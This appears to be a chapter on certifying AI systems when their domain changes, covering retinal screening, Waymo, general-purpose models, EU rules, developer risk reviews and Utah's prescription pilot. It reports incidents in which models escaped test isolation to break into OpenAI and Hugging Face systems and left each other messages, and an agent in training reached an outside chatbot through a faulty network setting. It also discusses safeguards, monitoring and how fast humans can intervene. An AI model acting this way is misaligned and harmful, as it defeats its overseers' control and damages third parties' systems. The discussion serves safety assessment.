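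A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, set out in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), deals with this by adding a term for the difference between the old and new right answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that even a distance of zero may not be enough for a successful transfer. The extra term is hard to use in practice because experts have to label cases under the new rule to estimate it, and they might as well test the program on those cases. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) adds that the term isn't properly defined for cases that occur in only one of the two settings.

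A certifier can usually get a more precise estimate than the bound gives by using separate error rates for different kinds of case. Suppose the storeroom terminal wrongly refuses 1 per cent of unmasked staff and 5 per cent of masked staff. The hospital wants another terminal outside an operating theatre, in a corridor with the same lighting.

| | Share at the storeroom | Share at the theatre | Wrongly refused |
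|---|---|---|---|
| Bare faces | 70% | 30% | 1% |
| Masks | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Face shields | 0% | 20% | Unknown |

At the storeroom, the terminal refuses 2.2 per cent of staff. The distance between the two mixes is 0.4, so the upper bound on the theatre's refusal rate is about 42 per cent. The separate rates narrow the range to between 2.8 and 22.8 per cent, because bare faces and masks together contribute 2.8 percentage points and face shields contribute between 0 and 20. If the hospital will tolerate 4 per cent overall, the new test should measure the refusal rate for people in face shields, and the terminal passes if that rate is no more than 6 per cent.

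Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this idea into a method for driving software. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. They then weight the records by how often each situation occurs. A record also carries an uncertainty, which in the simplest case is

u = 2 ÷ (number of trials + 2)

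A situation with 98 trials has an uncertainty of 0.02, and one with no trials has an uncertainty of 1. After a move to a new city, the engineers can change the weights and see which common situations have hardly any evidence. Herd and colleagues applied the method to software that detects pedestrians and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. But the method assumes that the failure rate within a situation is roughly constant. "Rain at night" in the new city may include flooded streets that the old city never had, and the engineers would then need to define a new situation with its own record.

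### The same program at a different prevalence

Even if the overall error rate hardly changes, a system may stop meeting its criteria. Take a retinal program with a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent, roughly the results of the original IDx-DR trial. As in breast screening, the share of positive results that are right depends on the share p of patients who have the disease:

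(p × 0.87) ÷ (p × 0.87 + (1 − p) × 0.09)

| | 24% have the disease | 4% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients with a positive result, per 1,000 screened | 209 | 35 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 68 | 86 |
| Positive results that are right | 75% | 29% |
| Negative results that are right | 96% | 99% |
| Overall error | 10.0% | 9.2% |

If the certificate requires at least half of positive results to be right, the program passes in the first clinic and fails in the second. A certifier who looked only at the overall error would miss this, because that figure is slightly lower in the second clinic. The program fails wherever fewer than about 9.4 per cent of patients have the disease. To meet the requirement at a prevalence of 4 per cent with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 96.4 per cent.

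A figure of 29 per cent may be acceptable if a positive result only leads to an eye examination that the patient was due to have anyway, but it would not be if the result led straight to treatment.

Comparing two operational design domains can miss this difference. Christensen and colleagues define two domains as similar if they lead to the same set of outputs, so the two clinics would probably count as similar. This definition may be useful for comparing descriptions of domains, but it isn't enough to justify applying a test result from one domain to another.

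### Eye screening for children and with other cameras

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use in adults with a single camera model. Children with diabetes need screening too, but they have less retinopathy, and their retinas often reflect light in ways that could cause errors in a program developed for adults. In *The SEE Study* (2021), Wolf and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 310 patients aged 5 to 21 at a paediatric diabetes centre. Retina specialists graded the same images without seeing the program's results.

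| | Adults, original trial | Ages 5 to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85.7% (42.1% to 99.6%) |
| Specificity | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 79.3% (74.3% to 83.8%) |

The second sensitivity is almost the same as the first, but it comes from only seven young people with more than mild retinopathy, of whom the program found six. A program that misses more than half of cases could produce that result. The evidence on specificity is much firmer, because nearly 300 participants did not have the disease, and it points to a real decline. About 61 of them got a false alarm, so only around 9 per cent of positive results were right. The prevalence calculation alone would have given a higher figure, because it uses the specificity found in adults, which apparently did not carry over to young people.

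The program could still be worth using. In a later randomised trial, Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people either the AI examination during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the second. An extra false alarm is a small drawback if most of these patients would otherwise go unexamined. That is a reason to set different criteria for children, but it does not justify assuming that the adult results apply to them.

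Makers have generally run new tests for new cameras, as the maker of IDx-DR did for its handheld version. AEYE-DS, which the FDA first cleared with a table-top camera, needed a further clearance in 2024 for a handheld one. Retesting is sensible because a handheld camera changes both the image and the operator's task. The software's security tests and the definition of the disease can stay the same, but makers have to measure the share of usable images and the accuracy again.

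### Waymo in new cities

Waymo began carrying passengers in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June. When it enters a new city, it in effect treats general driving skill as already demonstrated and retests what the new streets might change. Its staff map the streets, and specialists ride in the cars while the software drives. The company compares how the software drives there with how it drives elsewhere, looks for local peculiarities, and carries its own employees before the public.

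The crash record so far is consistent with this approach. Waymo has had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in either city, but only Austin's record is long enough to show a rate below that of human drivers. To show the same in Atlanta, Waymo would need to drive about 3 ÷ 0.22 = 13.6 million miles without such a crash, 5 million more than it had driven there by the end of June 2026.

An assessor may want to fill this gap with miles driven in other cities. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much such evidence should count. In their example, an automated vehicle has driven through a city in winter without a failure, and an assessor wants to know how safe the same vehicle will be there in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions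 make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. The assessor also starts out 80 per cent confident that the failure rate in each season is at most one in 10,000 scenarios.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how confident the assessor can be that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000, taking the lowest answer compatible with all these beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, it is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 further summer scenarios would. A winter scenario is therefore worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. The benefit also levels off, because more winter driving can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

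The calculation is a hypothetical example, so the ratio of eight to one does not apply generally. The method also requires a good reason to think that the new domain is no worse. A move from summer to winter or a taxi company's first season of snow would not qualify. Whether Atlanta qualifies is debatable, since human drivers have more serious crashes per mile there than in Los Angeles.

Crash counts can also miss a problem. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times that autumn. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. It had already updated that software, but the district reported further violations after the update. No child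 was hurt, so no count of injuries would have included these incidents.

The recall covered software across the fleet, which suggests a general fault rather than one caused by the new cities. Drivers all over the United States have to stop for school buses, and Waymo had driven in Phoenix for years. Both sets of reports did come from cities where Waymo had only recently started, and local differences in buses or road layout may have contributed. But Austin was also unusually likely to discover a general fault, because cameras on the district's buses record cars that pass illegally. A city without such cameras could have had just as many violations and reported none.

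The number of reports therefore isn't enough to answer the question. An investigator would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for the same software version in an old and a new city. Suppose the cars in Austin had passed one stopped bus in every 100. About 300 encounters in Phoenix without a violation would show that the rate there was lower. If Phoenix had a similar rate, the fault would have been present before the move, and the old certificate would have been wrong. An easier test is to drive past the same staged bus in both cities, in several positions and kinds of light. On the public evidence, the weakness seems more likely to be a general one that the new city exposed than a purely local one.

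The case also shows that earlier evidence can support one claim in the new domain but not another. Waymo's miles are good evidence about serious crashes, but a certifier who wanted to know whether the cars stop for school buses needed to test that separately.

### Plan a targeted study

Suppose a clinic for teenagers with diabetes wants to use a retinal program certified for adults and a table-top camera. The clinic has a handheld camera, and about 4 per cent of its patients have the retinal disease. The first step is to write down what each piece of earlier evidence depends on.

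| Earlier evidence | Depends on | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests and software records | Same version and computer | Keeps them |
| Hazard analysis | Adults, trained staff, table-top camera | Keeps the list and adds hazards for teenagers and the new camera |
| Share of positive results that are right | Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity | Recalculates it |
| Share of usable images | Camera, room and operators | Repeats the test |
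| Sensitivity and specificity | Camera and patients' eyes | Repeats the tests |

The recalculation should come first because it takes little effort. Even if the adult sensitivity and specificity carried over perfectly, only 29 per cent of positive results would be right. A clinic that requires at least half of them to be right can end the assessment there or ask for a different program.

If 29 per cent is acceptable, the clinic sets its requirements and works out how many new patients it needs. It might require a sensitivity above 75 per cent and a specificity above 85 per cent, each shown at the 5 per cent significance level. The adult results still help with planning because they suggest how well the program might do.

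| | New cases | Right answers needed | Chance of passing if the adult results carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with the disease | 70 | 59 | 81% |
| Teenagers without it | 200 | 179 | 81% |

The chance of passing both tests is only about two in three, so a clinic that can recruit more patients should do so. It should count patients, not eyes, because results from two eyes of the same person are not independent. If the camera produces no usable image for one patient in ten, the clinic needs about 300 patients to get 270 results, and it should also report the 30 patients without usable images.

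The main expense is finding 70 teenagers with the disease, which would take about 1,750 patients if the clinic tested everyone who came in. It could instead test a little over 200 ordinary patients and find the teenagers with the disease at specialist eye clinics. But patients already seeing a specialist often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The clinic should therefore choose cases of the severity that screening would typically find, and report the results for each level of severity.

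Old results should replace testing on new cases only if there is a good argument that the new setting is no harder. There isn't one here, because specificity fell when IDx-DR moved from adults to younger patients. The argument would be much stronger for a second clinic with the same camera and similar teenagers, and a smaller check might be enough there.

The clinic should record the outcome in the same form as the old evidence, with each claim next to its assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking every safety claim to its assumptions and checking during operation that those assumptions still hold. For this clinic, that means monitoring the share of rejected images, the patients' ages and the camera model. If the clinic changes cameras, staff can then see which two rows of the table to retest.

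## Certify general-purpose models and agents

The clinic for teenagers could sort its old evidence because a retinal program does one job. A general-purpose AI model may summarise a contract, write software and answer a question about chest pain within the same hour. An agent uses such a model to carry out a series of actions with tools like a web browser or a company's database, and it also chooses many of its own steps. Safety criteria come from an application, so a certifier assessing the model by itself has nothing to derive them from.

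In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it practically impossible to describe the possible inputs of such a model systematically, as an operational design domain does for a car. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are collections of tasks for comparing models. Like the scratch detector's overall accuracy, a benchmark score is an average that can hide complete failure on a rare kind of task.

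A certifier has four main options. It can certify each application but not the model, certify the model for hazards present in every application, do both, or license a system for a role after supervised practice.

### Certify each application

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions make no sense without a context. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks people into opening something harmful. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could prevent such emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Similarly, someone can have a model summarise a news story accurately and add the misleading context afterwards.

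They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also think it is pointless to test whether a model can be misused, because every model can be. Testers should instead find out what a model lets attackers do that they couldn't do before. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking tool around its own model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

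For certification, this would mean issuing certificates for an email service or a hiring tool, but not for the model inside. However, the essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument is weaker for accidents, bias and hostile inputs. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This is fair, but it doesn't settle which measures belong in which place.

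An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a more serious problem for this option. During an internal test of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had reduced safeguards for the test and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A certifier who looked only at applications would never have examined that model. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) had already complained that many proposed rules ignore what it actually takes to create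 powerful AI safely.

An internal test is arguably an application too, so it seems OpenAI should have assessed the test set-up before running it. The set-up mattered because the agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI used to import software components, and they left each other messages on the same service. To recognise the danger, though, the assessors would also have needed to know how capable the model was.

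### Certify the model for hazards that follow it

Some of a model's abilities are present in every application built on it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. It would be wasteful for a thousand companies that build on Astra to discover this ability separately, and most would lack the skills to do so.

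Even this threshold mentions tools and access, so a certificate would have to specify them. It would also need a list of hazards, and such lists leave gaps. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model, fall outside these categories.

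Showing that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one. A single success demonstrates the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or gave up too early. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still believed that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. That may well be correct, but a certificate should present it as an expert judgement.

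A certificate for a model is therefore most credible when it is narrow. It might state that skilled testers, given named tools and a month, did not get a particular version of the model to produce a working attack on a particular kind of system. That result would give a hospital no evidence about the quality of the model's medical advice.

### Certify both layers

Mock and colleagues want assessors to ask whether the model is trustworthy and, separately, whether the product built on it does its particular job. They compare this with ordinary software. A company tests its payroll program to check that it pays people correctly, and it needs those tests just as much if a model wrote some of the code. They expect model providers to answer the question about the model only under pressure from the law or customers, because these companies have so much market power.

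In their procedure, a developer defines the application's task and domain, analyses the risks, chooses the measures, and only then selects a model. This order is sensible because a company that starts with a favourite model may write criteria that the model already meets.

The certifier of a model and the certifier of a product built on it may each assume that the other has checked something, as can happen with general and sector standards. Suppose a provider has shown that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests in English for dangerous drug doses. A company uses the model to build a health service for Polish speakers and relies on the provider's result. The model and the service are both certified, but nobody has tested refusals in Polish. The company should check every assumption in the model's certificate, as car makers do with the safety manual of a reused part.

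The application layer can limit the consequences of an agent's actions even if nobody can list all its tasks. The certifier can specify which files an agent may read, which accounts it may use, how much it may spend, and which actions need a person's approval. If an agent that arranges business trips can reserve a flight but only a person can pay, a wrong reservation costs little. These limits need their own tests, because the agents in OpenAI's July incident escaped through a service they were allowed to use.

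### The EU's rules for models and for systems

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models and adds more for models that pose "systemic risk". All providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

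None of this leads to a certificate, because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for models or give notified bodies a role. A provider can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI may assess during development and after release.

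A company that builds on someone else's model can become a provider in two separate ways. A high-risk purpose alone can make it the provider of a high-risk system, as with the recruiting tool built on an unmodified chatbot. Whether it becomes the provider of a model depends on computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines from 2025, this happens if

computing power for the modification > ⅓ × computing power for the original model

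If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25.

| What the company does | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sells an unmodified general chatbot as a tool for ranking job applicants | Yes | No |
| Retrains the model slightly on its own hiring records and sells the same tool | Yes | No |
| Retrains the model with half the original computing power and offers it for general use | Not for that reason alone | Yes |

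Because of the threshold, small companies do not have to document a model as a large developer would every time they adjust one. But the threshold is based on computing power, so dangerous changes can fall below it. Someone could use a tiny fraction of the original computing power, far below the threshold, to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The rules for high-risk systems would not apply either, unless that person also gave the model a high-risk purpose.

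### License a system for a role

Medical licensing, which doesn't list the cases a doctor may treat, could be a model for certifying an AI system whose role is too varied for a complete set of test cases. Future doctors pass examinations and then treat patients under supervision, and their supervisors gradually let them do more alone. A licensing board can later restrict or withdraw the licence. Similarly, the AI system would first pass a written test. A professional would then approve each of its decisions for a while, and later check only a sample.

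The comparison with doctors has limits. A person who can diagnose a rare lung disease can almost certainly also tell a left lung from a right one, but a model may do well on difficult questions and fail an easy one, so we can infer less about its performance on questions the examination didn't cover. A model's errors can also affect far more people. If a doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year makes a serious error with one in 1,000, two patients suffer. At the same error rate, a model used for ten million patients would harm 10,000, perhaps all with the same unusual condition. Finally, a supplier can replace a model overnight, so the licence would have to name the version.

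Supervised practice can test an AI system faster than a human trainee, because a thousand clinics could supervise copies of the same version at once and collect more cases in a week than a doctor sees in years. The method works best where the supervisor can judge each decision and mistakes become apparent quickly.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI gives its models more freedom in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, use by staff and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to evaluate both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

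| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| Release | A much wider range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

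Before staff may use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Before release, the company runs more safety tests and reviews the alarms from staff use. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

These reviews apply the same reasoning as a reassessment for a new use, even if the model hasn't changed. A hospital could introduce an agent in the same way, first giving it a copy of old records, then letting it read current ones, and finally letting it change appointments.

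A review before each stage can't catch everything, so it also matters how fast someone can intervene. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI now has a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Any certificate that relies on human intervention should state both how long it takes to notice a problem and how long it takes to stop the system.

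OpenAI's reviews are closer to a maker's declaration than to certification. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company also wants structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

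### When low risk depends on limited abilities

In August 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect their behaviour in general, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

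In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there were one.

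A certifier has to know which of these reasons supports the conclusion, because they don't last equally long. Harm of this kind requires a model that is able to cause it, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it is able and tries)

Suppose the probability that a model can cause catastrophic harm is 1 per cent. The probability of harm is then at most 1 per cent, even if nothing is known about the other two factors. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause such harm, the upper limit rises to 50 per cent, even if its alignment and safeguards are no worse. To bring the limit back to 1 per cent, the developer would have to show that the product of the other two factors is at most 2 per cent. Old tests of the safeguards might not help, because a more capable model may find ways round the safeguards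 that the earlier one missed.

A certificate that relies on a model's limited abilities should therefore lapse when those abilities grow, even before its expiry date. The certifier needs a test of the relevant ability and a limit well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a person four hours, the danger is estimated to begin at 32 hours, and the length of task that new models can complete doubles every four months. The model's successors would reach the dangerous level after three doublings, or a year. If the danger could begin at 16 hours instead, the certificate should last no longer than eight months.

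The certificate should also lapse if the test stops working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated, which means models do too well for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if experts can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

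Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had lasted eleven months, and it raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A developer that relies on a safeguard should regularly try to defeat it.

Some developers want one assessment to cover several models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to apply to future models within a specified scope. This reduces the work of reassessing minor updates, but if the conclusion depends on the model's limited abilities, the scope should exclude any model that does noticeably better on the relevant tests than the one assessed.

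METR has gained more access and independence as an outside reviewer of Anthropic. Its October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Since mid-October, six METR staff have had almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. Certifiers in other fields would find this access unusually good, but METR has it only because Anthropic agreed to it.

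### Utah's AI prescription renewals

A pilot program in Utah comes close to licensing an AI for a role. Doctronic, an AI chatbot, renews prescriptions online without a doctor's visit. State and federal law do not allow an AI program to do this. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the legal requirements and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) gives the severe shortage of clinicians as the reason.

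The pilot covers only about 190 common medicines, each of which a doctor must have already prescribed to the patient. It excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the program may renew medicines in that class without their prior approval.

Whether 250 is enough depends on the error rate Utah would tolerate. The table shows how likely the doctors are to see no harmful renewals, assuming that they would recognise one and that the cases are independent.

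| True rate of harmful renewals | Chance of none in 250 | Expected number in the next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 10 |

The review would probably catch a plainly unsafe program, but it would provide little evidence about rarer errors. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is harmful, doctors would have to review about 3,000 in a row without finding a harmful one. They could do this after release by checking a random sample, as long as the program stops renewing a class of medicine when they find a serious mistake.

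Doctors who review a renewal may also miss what the program missed. Suppose a woman asks for more of a blood-pressure medicine that can harm an unborn child, and doesn't mention that she is pregnant. The program approves the renewal, and a doctor who sees only her answers agrees, even though the renewal is dangerous. To catch such errors, Utah would need to follow up with some patients, or at least compare renewals with pharmacy and hospital records.

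Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. The plans differed in four cases, so the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Agreement with doctors is useful evidence, but urgent care is a different task from prescription renewals, and the figure doesn't show whether any of the four disagreements would have harmed a patient.

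*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot halted. This dispute was the pilot's most visible result by July 2026. The most useful results would be the share of requests that the program passes to a doctor, the share of its approvals that doctors reverse, and the number of patients harmed. Utah should compare the harm with what happens to similar patients without the program, because someone who can't get an appointment and runs out of tablets is also at risk.

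The reviewed renewals are evidence only for the version of the system and the class of medicine that the doctors checked. If Doctronic replaces the underlying model, the count of 250 should start again. Starting a patient on a new medicine is a different decision from renewing an old one, so it would need a full reassessment.

### Health advice from general chatbots

A patient in Utah can also ask a general chatbot whether to stop taking a tablet that makes her dizzy. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and EU medical device law also starts from the maker's stated purpose. A company that offers a general assistant and claims no medical purpose can therefore usually avoid both sets of rules, even if many people ask the assistant about their health, and nobody has to review the assistant's first 250 answers.

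One argument for this difference is that the chatbot can't issue a prescription, and its user can still ask a doctor. Another is that if every program that can answer a health question needed approval as a medical device, almost every general chatbot would need it. But a chatbot can harm a patient without prescribing anything, for example if a wrong answer leads her to stop taking her tablets. Rare errors can also affect many people. If people ask ten million health questions a week and one answer in 100,000 leads somebody to delay emergency care, 100 people a week will delay it.

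If a company declares no applications for its model, certifying only declared applications would miss risks such as overreliance on medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude this risk from their argument and think that studying models makes sense here. One suitable criterion would be that the model recognises emergencies, since someone may describe the signs of a stroke even to a chatbot that sells airline tickets. To show that the model fails to recommend an ambulance in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases, a tester would need about 300 independent cases without a miss.

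The test should have ordinary people describe symptoms in their own words, because a chatbot can respond only to what they mention. Testing the model alone may overstate how well it works when people use it. In the GPT-4 trial, for example, the model did much better by itself than the doctors who used it.

Beyond emergencies, the stricter rules could begin when the company gives the chatbot a medical purpose. It does so if it advertises the chatbot for checking symptoms, connects it to medical records or adds a feature for managing medicines, even if the terms of use disclaim any medical purpose. A regulator could then require the same kind of evidence as for other medical software, starting with the features that people are most likely to act on without asking a doctor.
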